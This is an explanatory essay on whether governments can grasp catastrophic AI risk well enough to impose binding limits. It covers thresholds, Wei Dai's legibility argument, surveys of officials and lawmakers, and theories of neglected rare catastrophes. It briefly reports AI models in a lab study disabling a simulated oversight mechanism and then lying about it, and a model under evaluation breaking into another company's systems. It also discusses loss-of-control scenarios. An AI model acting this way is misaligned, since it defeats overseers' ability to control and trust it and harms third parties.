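# Whether governments can see the risk from advanced AI clearly enough to impose binding limits, and why no danger threshold is known

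## What it would mean for governments to see and restrict the risk

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI did one job, such as playing chess. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that an early version of the British government's definition measured systems against "today's most advanced models" and that a later version dropped "today's", so a system that was at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be there. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the companies that do it are American or Chinese.

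The capabilities of advanced AI change faster than official accounts of them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, recorded gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and reliable completion of some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Those results describe 2025, and as of December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also settled famous open problems in mathematics, and companies run them as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

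Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Much of the worry is about weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The other major worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require systems with the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and that people would have to deploy those systems with enough access to do harm. They judged that the systems of late 2025 were not capable enough. One of their reasons, that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, has since weakened.

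Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can act early on weak evidence and perhaps entrench a useless rule, or wait for evidence that may come too late.

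### From statements to bans

"Doing something about AI" covers government actions of very different force. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. Statement: a government says publicly that the risk exists.
2. Voluntary commitment: companies promise precautions that no court can enforce.
3. Duty to report: the law makes companies publish their safety plans or tell an authority about accidents.
4. Duty to test: the law makes companies check their models for dangerous abilities.
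5. Power to block: an authority can stop the release of a model, or order a company to switch one off.
6. Ban: the law forbids a whole class of systems, whatever tests an individual model might pass.

Governments and AI companies have already taken several steps short of binding limits. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 declared that particular safety risks arise at the AI frontier. At a summit in Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a further set of promises. These include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). No court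 enforces the accord, which the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as a moral commitment.

Legal requirements begin at the third rung. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the rules that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires the makers of the largest models to evaluate them. In the United States, the power to block models was still a proposal in autumn 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one version, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down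 a model in certain emergencies.

A binding restriction is a legally enforceable limit on building or releasing AI, such as a ban or a power to block. Statements and promises do not qualify. A duty to report does not qualify either, even when backed by heavy fines, because a company can file every report and still release whatever it likes.

A duty to test is hard to classify because it restricts a company only if a bad result has some legal consequence for the model. A law that requires the test but lets the company decide how to respond to the result restricts it no more than a reporting rule does. The EU's Act is a borderline case, since it requires companies to look for serious risks and reduce those they find. The "duty of care" that American senators were debating in September 2026 is also hard to classify. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic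 Risks* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Whether this would restrict developers depends on what happens when their answer is inadequate. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, which would clearly be a restriction.

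### Three things that people call a threshold

Many of these rules and promises refer to thresholds, a word people use for at least three different things. An ordinary road bridge has thresholds of all these kinds.

The danger threshold for AI is the point beyond which catastrophe becomes likely. Like the load at which a bridge would collapse, it exists whether or not anyone knows what it is.

A weight-limit sign on a bridge tells drivers how much the bridge may safely carry, not the load that would break it. US federal regulations (eCFR) define "load posting" as signs that show this maximum safe vehicle load. Engineers work it out from the bridge's plans and from measurements and other inspection findings. A trigger threshold for AI is like the number on the sign. It is a measurable line, chosen by people, that sets off a duty when a model crosses it. The EU has set its line at 10<sup>25</sup>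 FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies mostly prefer capability thresholds, which are trigger thresholds based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

Behind the sign lies a failure rate that the designers accept, because no bridge is certain to stand. The American design code aims for a chance of failure of about 2 in 10,000 for a single girder, according to Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Calibration of the Live Load Factor in LRFD Design Guidelines*. Engineers express that target as a "reliability index" of 3.5. If strength and load both follow a normal distribution, the index is

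$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}$$

where μ<sub>R</sub> is the average strength, μ<sub>Q</sub> the average load, and the two σ terms measure how much each varies. An index of 3.5 means that the average strength exceeds the average load by three and a half times their combined spread.

The corresponding idea for AI is an acceptable-risk level, a stated probability and severity of harm that a society or regulator agrees to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues collect several such figures from other dangerous industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits,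 operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Bridge designers choose a failure rate, estimate how strong girders are and how heavy the traffic will be over a 75-year life, and calculate the permitted load from these. They don't have to break the bridge or know the exact breaking load of a particular girder, because they know how strength varies across many girders. Their data need not be perfect. The researchers who first calibrated the code lacked reliable American figures, so they used the weights of 9,250 heavy trucks from a 1970s survey in Ontario. Kwon and colleagues later checked the result for Missouri against about 41 million records from roadside weighing stations, and found that most typical bridges there fell slightly short of the 3.5 target.

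AI thresholds are currently set without a reliable calculation of the risk. Koessler and colleagues would prefer to set them in the order bridge engineers use: decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed the acceptable level. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, so for now they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They regard training computation as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a good way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

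*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that a capability threshold often takes the place of an acceptable-risk level. Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Bengio and colleagues found that there is no established way to validate a company's decision, before a release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

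Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" to mean a level of acceptable risk, but OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the same phrase for its capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a sensible test for any such threshold, whatever it is called. Several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. A threshold can pass this test and still be set in the wrong place, because agreement that a model has crossed it doesn't show where the danger begins.

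### The argument in four steps

Many people who follow AI policy expect governments to stay on the lower rungs for a long time. Their reasoning comes down to this:

1. Governments impose costly limits only on risks that they can understand.
2. To understand a risk, they need a track record or a usable probability, a known point of danger, and agreement among experts.
3. Catastrophic risk from AI lacks all of these.
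4. So binding restrictions will not come until science settles the matter or a disaster happens.

The opening premise requires the risk to be what the writer Wei Dai calls "legible", meaning that decision-makers can understand it, and recognise that it is unsolved, from the information they have. The "known point of danger" in the premise is the danger threshold. A trigger threshold would not meet the requirement, because a legislature can quickly write one into law.

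The argument is a prediction, not a recommendation. People who think the danger is grave may despair at it, while those who think the evidence is too thin to justify restrictions may be glad if it is right. A disaster would supply a track record, but it would not by itself show where the danger threshold lies or bring experts into agreement. The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that a bad enough disaster would make up for whatever is still missing.

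Each step has opponents. People who think governments respond to public fear, lobbying and rivalry at least as much as to understanding would reject the opening premise. A reader of *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) might reject it too. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and favours light rules, describes a new American Congress that wants heavy regulation and an administration that wants light regulation and can veto what Congress passes. If he is right, the two sides want different things, and a clearer view of the risk might not lead them to agree.

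Many risk managers would find the list of requirements in step 2 too long. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to make decisions about dangerous models without a trustworthy probability or a known danger threshold. Supporters of precaution go further. They think that when the possible harm is extreme, a government can understand enough to act from its severity alone.

According to step 3, the empty record makes a real danger hard to see. Experts who find catastrophic loss of control implausible instead take the empty record as a sign that the danger is small. Others object that the record is not empty. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on some harms, including those from cybersecurity vulnerabilities, as robust, and report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling,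 theory and laboratory studies. In one such study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Step 3 therefore describes loss of control better than misuse, and a person could accept it for loss of control alone.

The argument's conclusion draws the most open opposition, much of it from lawyers. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, the American states have a political opening, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens now. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a legislature could write an enforceable rule about how companies build and release models without knowing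 where the danger threshold lies. A defender of the argument would answer that a workable rule still needs politicians willing to accept its downsides.

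## What makes a risk understandable to policymakers

Wei Dai's short essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) introduced the word "legible" to the debate. Dai calls an unsolved safety problem legible if the heads of AI companies and government policymakers can recognise that it is unsolved, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. Real problems lie on a spectrum, but Dai uses two groups to keep the argument simple.

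Seeing that a problem is unsolved matters as much as understanding it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of statements by members of Congress, quotes Representative Don Beyer's complaint about people in the industry who answer worries with "we can always unplug it". Someone who accepts that answer may understand the danger but thinks it is already dealt with, so the problem isn't legible to them in Dai's sense.

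Dai's argument runs like this:

1. Leaders will not release a system, or allow its release, while they can see a serious problem that nobody has solved.
2. They may well release it despite a serious problem that they cannot see.
3. The release date therefore depends on when researchers solve the visible problems.
4. Solving those sooner brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones.

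Some invented dates show the mechanism. Suppose a company could build a dangerously powerful system by 2028, and researchers will solve its one visible problem in 2032 and its one hidden problem in 2035. The company releases the system in 2032, and the world lives with the hidden problem for three years. If extra effort solves the visible problem in 2029, the company releases the system in 2029 and the exposure doubles to six years. In general,

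$$\text{years of exposure} = \max\bigl(0,\; H - \max(C, V)\bigr)$$

where C is the year the system is ready, V the year researchers solve the last visible problem, and H the year they solve the last hidden one. Now suppose that somebody explains the hidden problem to the company in time. The release then waits until 2035 and the exposure falls to zero. This is why Dai thinks that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and why he gives work on problems that are already highly legible a low or even negative value for preventing human extinction.

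A partial success could do harm in the same way. Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, for resting its public case too heavily on one danger, an AI takeover caused by misaligned goals. If someone found a convincing way to give AI systems the goals that people intend, the public would lose its reason for holding back, but the problems nobody had explained would remain.

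### What Dai's readers objected

Most objections were to the first step. One reader called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that the right incentives can keep people from noticing even quite obvious problems. A third remarked that software companies have long rushed out products, believing they could patch them later.

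Dai answered that the argument still works if "legible problems" becomes "problems that are actually likely to hold up a release". This saves the argument, but the amended version is about how leaders behave, whatever their reasons, rather than what they understand. It therefore no longer helps answer whether a clearer view of the risk would lead governments to act.

Competition makes the difficulty worse. One respondent predicts that pressure from rivals would lead leaders to release a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. If that is right, both Dai's diagnosis and his remedy fail, because explaining a hidden problem to such leaders would not delay the release. Dai's first choice is to halt AI development while people search patiently for considerations they have missed, partly because a halt changes the least and so has the most foreseeable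 effects.

Other readers doubted that release is the right moment to watch. Current systems may not show the problems that will matter most in future ones, and a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training, before anyone decides to release the system. A small example came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into another company's systems, one of several such incidents that *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes. One of Dai's readers listed reasons why people fail to see a problem: it will affect only future systems, it takes many steps of reasoning to reach, it conflicts with a mistaken assumption about current systems, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. The last reason differs from the others because a person can fully understand an inconvenient problem.

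Another objection, a technical one that Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that hidden problems may depend on visible ones, so researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Several people asked Dai for examples. He found legible problems easy to name, but at first declined to name an illegible one, because most readers would either not understand it or dismiss it as unreal. He later published a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years, and reports that some have become more legible. Anyone who advises a government faces a related difficulty, because a minister cannot easily distinguish a real danger that nobody can explain from one that doesn't exist. One critic suspected that the more important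 problems tend to be the more legible ones, in which case searching for illegible problems would draw scarce talent away from urgent ones. Dai's distinction describes what will happen if important illegible problems exist, but doesn't establish that they do.

### Understanding, attention, belief and priority

Legibility differs from three other conditions that the dispute over the halt assumption tends to run together with it:

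- **Salient:** decision-makers are thinking about the risk.
- **Believed:** they think it is real.
- **Given priority:** they rank it above the other things they want.

A risk can get policymakers' attention without being understandable to them. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes an observer who considered it the most serious discussion of human-level AI Congress had ever held. The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The hearing got their attention, and some may have believed what they heard. But a film about machines enslaving humanity gives a legislator no idea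 which technical problem is unsolved or what a law should require.

Some policymakers could apparently follow the argument about a risk, but nobody has presented it to them. *Superintelligent AI*, a website by ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, states that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence. Yet roughly half of the previously uncommitted British politicians who met the group went on to sign its statement.

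Policymakers can pay attention to warnings about AI without believing them. In March 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI titled "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* reports that the hearing turned the discussion from doomsday scenarios to healthcare, manufacturing and robotics. People choose a title like that when they have heard the warnings and think them overblown, though some senators present may have disagreed.

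Finally, people can understand and believe in a danger and still put something else first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 acknowledges "the risks of imperfect alignment" but ranks them below the risks of moving too slowly. In a milder case, 87 percent of those who answered their survey of American security practitioners agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6 percent placed this among the three greatest threats (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

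These gaps call for different remedies. A briefing can help officials who don't understand the risk or haven't paid attention to it, but those who doubt it need evidence. Neither does much to sway an official who accepts the risk but ranks speed above it. That official might change course if the precaution became cheaper, if a rival accepted the same limit, or if voters began to punish inaction. One of Dai's readers argued bluntly that political and business elites already understand the alignment problem well enough and would take it up overnight if solving it were cheap.

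### Biological weapons and gradual loss of control

Dai counts help with biological weapons among the most legible problems, because most AI companies will not release a model that gives such help on demand. People can understand the risk without knowing how a language model works. It involves a familiar kind of attacker, such as a terrorist group or a hostile state, and obvious victims. It also has a precedent in the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

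Security officials do understand the risk of AI misuse. In the 2026 survey, 72 percent of respondents placed hostile misuse of AI, with biological and cyber weapons given as examples, among their top three threats. A smaller group of 25 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons answered more detailed questions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 70 percent of them expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapon development meaningfully within three years, and 12 percent thought it unlikely ever to do so. About half thought AI helps attackers more than defenders, and 12 percent thought the opposite.

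The amount of agreement surprised Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Perhaps security officials understand attackers better than biologists do. Or a familiar story may have made the danger easy for them to understand, but also made it seem larger or more certain than the laboratory evidence warrants.

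Gradual loss of control has none of these advantages. Companies, ministries and armies hand one task after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer know how to take the work back. Nobody intends the result, no particular group is the victim, and no date marks when it happened. One respondent to the survey worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". There is no precedent for a whole society losing control to machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also noted, as a reason for calm, that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

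Even so, 39 percent of the survey's respondents put people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats. Specialists do see this risk, then, but they disagree enormously about its size. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent. A spread that wide suggests that they were not all imagining the same event. The institute's press release misreported the median, saying that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario.

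Respondents were also divided over whether reliable warning signs would appear before AI with human-level knowledge in every field, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. In their written comments, many said the government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

Lawmakers have nonetheless written about loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, find it in California's AI safety law and in a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which suggests that the risk is not too strange to legislate on. Fitting it into routine government planning is harder. In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition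 already refers to AI as a "chronic risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He described the register as a collection of scenarios for emergency planning. A sudden escape by an AI system could be written as such a scenario, but a slow erosion of human skill has no clear starting point for planners to rehearse.

### What officials and lawmakers know

Older evidence suggests that policymakers' understanding of AI started low. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll of British members of Parliament, published in June 2023, in which 44 percent were optimistic about AI but only 23 percent felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. The poll predates most of today's AI laws and several generations of models.

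The most detailed evidence from 2026 is Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the OpenAI incident became public. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the American government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The researchers warn that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. The survey probably reflects the views of well-informed insiders, which may differ considerably from those of an average official.

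These insiders take catastrophe seriously but don't think it likely. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Forty percent of respondents gave this a probability of at least 5 percent, and 26 percent at least 10 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. When asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one.

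In the institute's best-known result, 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions rated the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their own limit. Another nine or so put both numbers in the same range, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits. The result does not show that most of the 111 respondents, let alone most security officials, think the risk is already too high.

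None of this tests knowledge, so the closest measure of understanding is what respondents wrote about their own community, which was harsh. They described a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", colleagues who underestimate the speed of progress, and a government that depends on companies' claims because it cannot check them. Some thought officials overestimate current AI, and one complained that leaders focus on risk so much that they hold back innovation. Yet among the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity questions, 93 percent favoured mandatory rules on AI's cybersecurity risks. For that group at least, limited understanding is a poor explanation for the lack of rules.

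Lawmakers are easier to study because they leave a public record. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for statements on AI by every member of Congress and a second to score them from 0 to 100. Roughly 20 of the 535 members appeared to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all fields. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Of the 21 members named in the paper, about a third were concerned mainly or only with beating China. Representative Nancy Mace said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She can imagine powerful AI, but she ranks the dangers differently from people who want it restricted.

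Three of the members most worried about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. This fits the idea that understanding AI makes people more concerned about it, though worried people may also be more likely to study it, as Beyer did late in his career.

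The count's author calls the scores noisy. The count is undated but precedes the incidents of July 2026, and voters elected a new Congress in November. A commenter who works in policy added that public statements are not the same as beliefs, and that a politician can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill to address it.

*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after the OpenAI incident. Both were already on the list, as was Bernie Sanders, whom *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Three people are weak evidence, but in these cases the new proposals came from politicians who already took powerful AI seriously.

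Members of Congress who talk about AI are often worried about something other than catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, reports that at a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy demand and its effect on the climate. Counting how often politicians mention AI would therefore overstate how often they think about catastrophe.

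ControlAI's campaign in Britain comes closer to an experiment because it shows what politicians do after someone explains the risk to them. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it started with no parliamentary contacts, the group had held more than 160 meetings and gathered 125 signatures. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5 percent signed. The writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

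That rate is high for such an unfamiliar subject, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who decline. The signatories include 93 members of the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 7 percent of the 650 MPs have signed.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the lawmakers signed, opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. A politician can sign this without believing in the extinction risk. The signatures show that many lawmakers will endorse binding rules after a single conversation, but it is much less clear how well they understand the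 danger or what they would give up to avoid it.

In March 2026 a cross-party group went further than signing and proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which eleven members co-sponsored. Campaigners also helped the member who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025, and he thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Speeches like his are therefore weak evidence of what lawmakers would have noticed on their own.

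Ministers control most of the legislation that passes in Britain. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence, but they mean that the officials best placed to restrict AI learn about it mainly from companies that would bear the cost of a restriction.

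## Why governments neglect rare global catastrophes

Even without lobbying from AI companies, officials might neglect a danger that has never happened. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, set out a theory of why people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource each gain by taking more of it, until together they ruin it. Fishing crews do this to a shared stock of fish, but they notice when the catch shrinks, and they or their government can set quotas. Societies can overcome such tragedies because they learn from experience, but a rare catastrophe gives them little or no experience to learn from. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, identifies three mechanisms that lead people to neglect rare catastrophes.

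### Missing memories, numbness and weak deterrence

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that people can therefore take excessive precautions when examples come readily to mind and neglect the risk when none do. Wiener calls this neglect the "unavailability heuristic". Films about catastrophes do not correct it. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a 2004 book on catastrophes by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. He thought that people can picture such disasters well enough but struggle to take their probability seriously, especially when no historical record shows how often they happen.

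Insurance buyers behave similarly. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), behavioural economists widely accept that people buy too little cover against rare, severe losses. Some buyers estimate the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower.

Wiener's second mechanism is "mass numbing", in which concern does not grow in step with the number of victims. An example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss, shows how much this could matter. He imagines three environmental problems that each kill 200 people on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that public concern grows with the square root of the death toll, so that a disaster has to kill four times as many people to cause twice the concern:

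| Problem | Average deaths | Average concern |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people will certainly die | 200 | 14.1 |
| A 50 percent chance that 400 people die | 200 | 10 |
| A one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die | 200 | 0.014 |

The possible mass catastrophe gets about a thousandth as much concern as the certain deaths. Sunstein would give the catastrophe the highest priority, because losing 200 million people would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200, but he worries that governments would often put it last.

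Experiments give this mechanism some support. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. People tended to accept the chance of a larger disaster in 13 of them and to avoid it in three, and the other three were mixed. But the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Wording also mattered a great deal. In a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 percent chose a gamble over a certain loss when the researchers described the outcomes as deaths. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. People may also choose a gamble because it offers some chance that nobody dies, rather than because of numbness.

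The remaining mechanism is "underdeterrence". Courts discourage dangerous behaviour by making people pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that amount. If its mistake kills everyone, no court will be left to hold it liable. Noam Kolt argued in a 2024 law review article that AI companies have limited reason to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the cost of harm spread across society.

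Company heads would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful apart from any legal penalty. That may not be enough if they think a rival will build the system anyway, or if they judge the danger to be small. Underdeterrence is therefore an argument for penalties that courts can collect before any harm occurs, such as a fine for skipping a safety test.

### Regulating after experience

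Governments usually regulate a danger after it has hurt people. Wiener argues that the best reason to act earlier is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. Regulators routinely handle uncertainty by approving a new product, watching what happens and withdrawing it if it proves harmful. They learn from the injuries what the rule should have been. This method cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves no one to write the rule.

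The argument applies fully only to harms that are final. If terrorists used AI to make a weapon that killed ten thousand people, governments would survive to respond and would probably know much more about what to restrict. Human extinction after a loss of control over AI would allow no response. Other disasters, such as handing an army or an economy to AI systems that people can no longer switch off, fall in between because people would survive them but could not reverse them.

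Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, so he does not conclude that governments should take every possible precaution. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives two examples: research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity.

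Wiener also thinks experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public tends to worry more than experts about dangers it has experienced. If so, politicians will hear about rare catastrophes from specialists but feel little pressure from voters.

### What voters reward

A limit on frontier AI would soon cost particular companies, workers and investors money. Any catastrophe it prevented would have come later, and nobody could identify the people it saved. Only about 4 percent of those people would be American, so an American president who imposed the limit would be asking voters to pay for a benefit that went mostly to foreigners. Each country has a reason to let another bear the cost. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's similar argument that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

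The best-known measurement of these incentives is in Healy and Malhotra's study of natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) combined results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. It compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the result, and it also adjusted for national swings.

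Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Voters rewarded the relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. By their rough calculation, spending an extra dollar per American on preparedness, or $291 million, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. They caution that the best projects were probably funded first, so further spending would do somewhat less good.

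Relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Impatience does not explain this pattern well, because voters did not reward preparedness even when a project began and ended within a single presidential term, and relief paid in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters' preference for individual payments is discouraging for anyone who wants limits on AI, since a limit would not pay them anything directly.

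Even a vivid disaster may hold attention only briefly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but the drop is very large.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent said the government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The preference persisted when respondents were given arguments for relief, and prevention measures on real ballots passed as often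 as other measures.

Both findings can be true. Voters may want prevention but never learn which politician provided it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misread the public, and a politician who made a precaution visible might get credit for it. But the surveys asked about spending on weather disasters and disease, and people who support flood defences may not support restricting a technology they use every day.

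### Multiplying a small chance by a vast loss

Economists have a standard way to correct for missing memories and numbness, which is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose that some danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive:

$$0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000 \text{ expected deaths per year}$$

Over a century, the chance of the catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. A policy that cut the yearly chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives a year on average. Even if a government valued each life at only $1 million, it should be willing to pay up to $800 billion a year for that policy.

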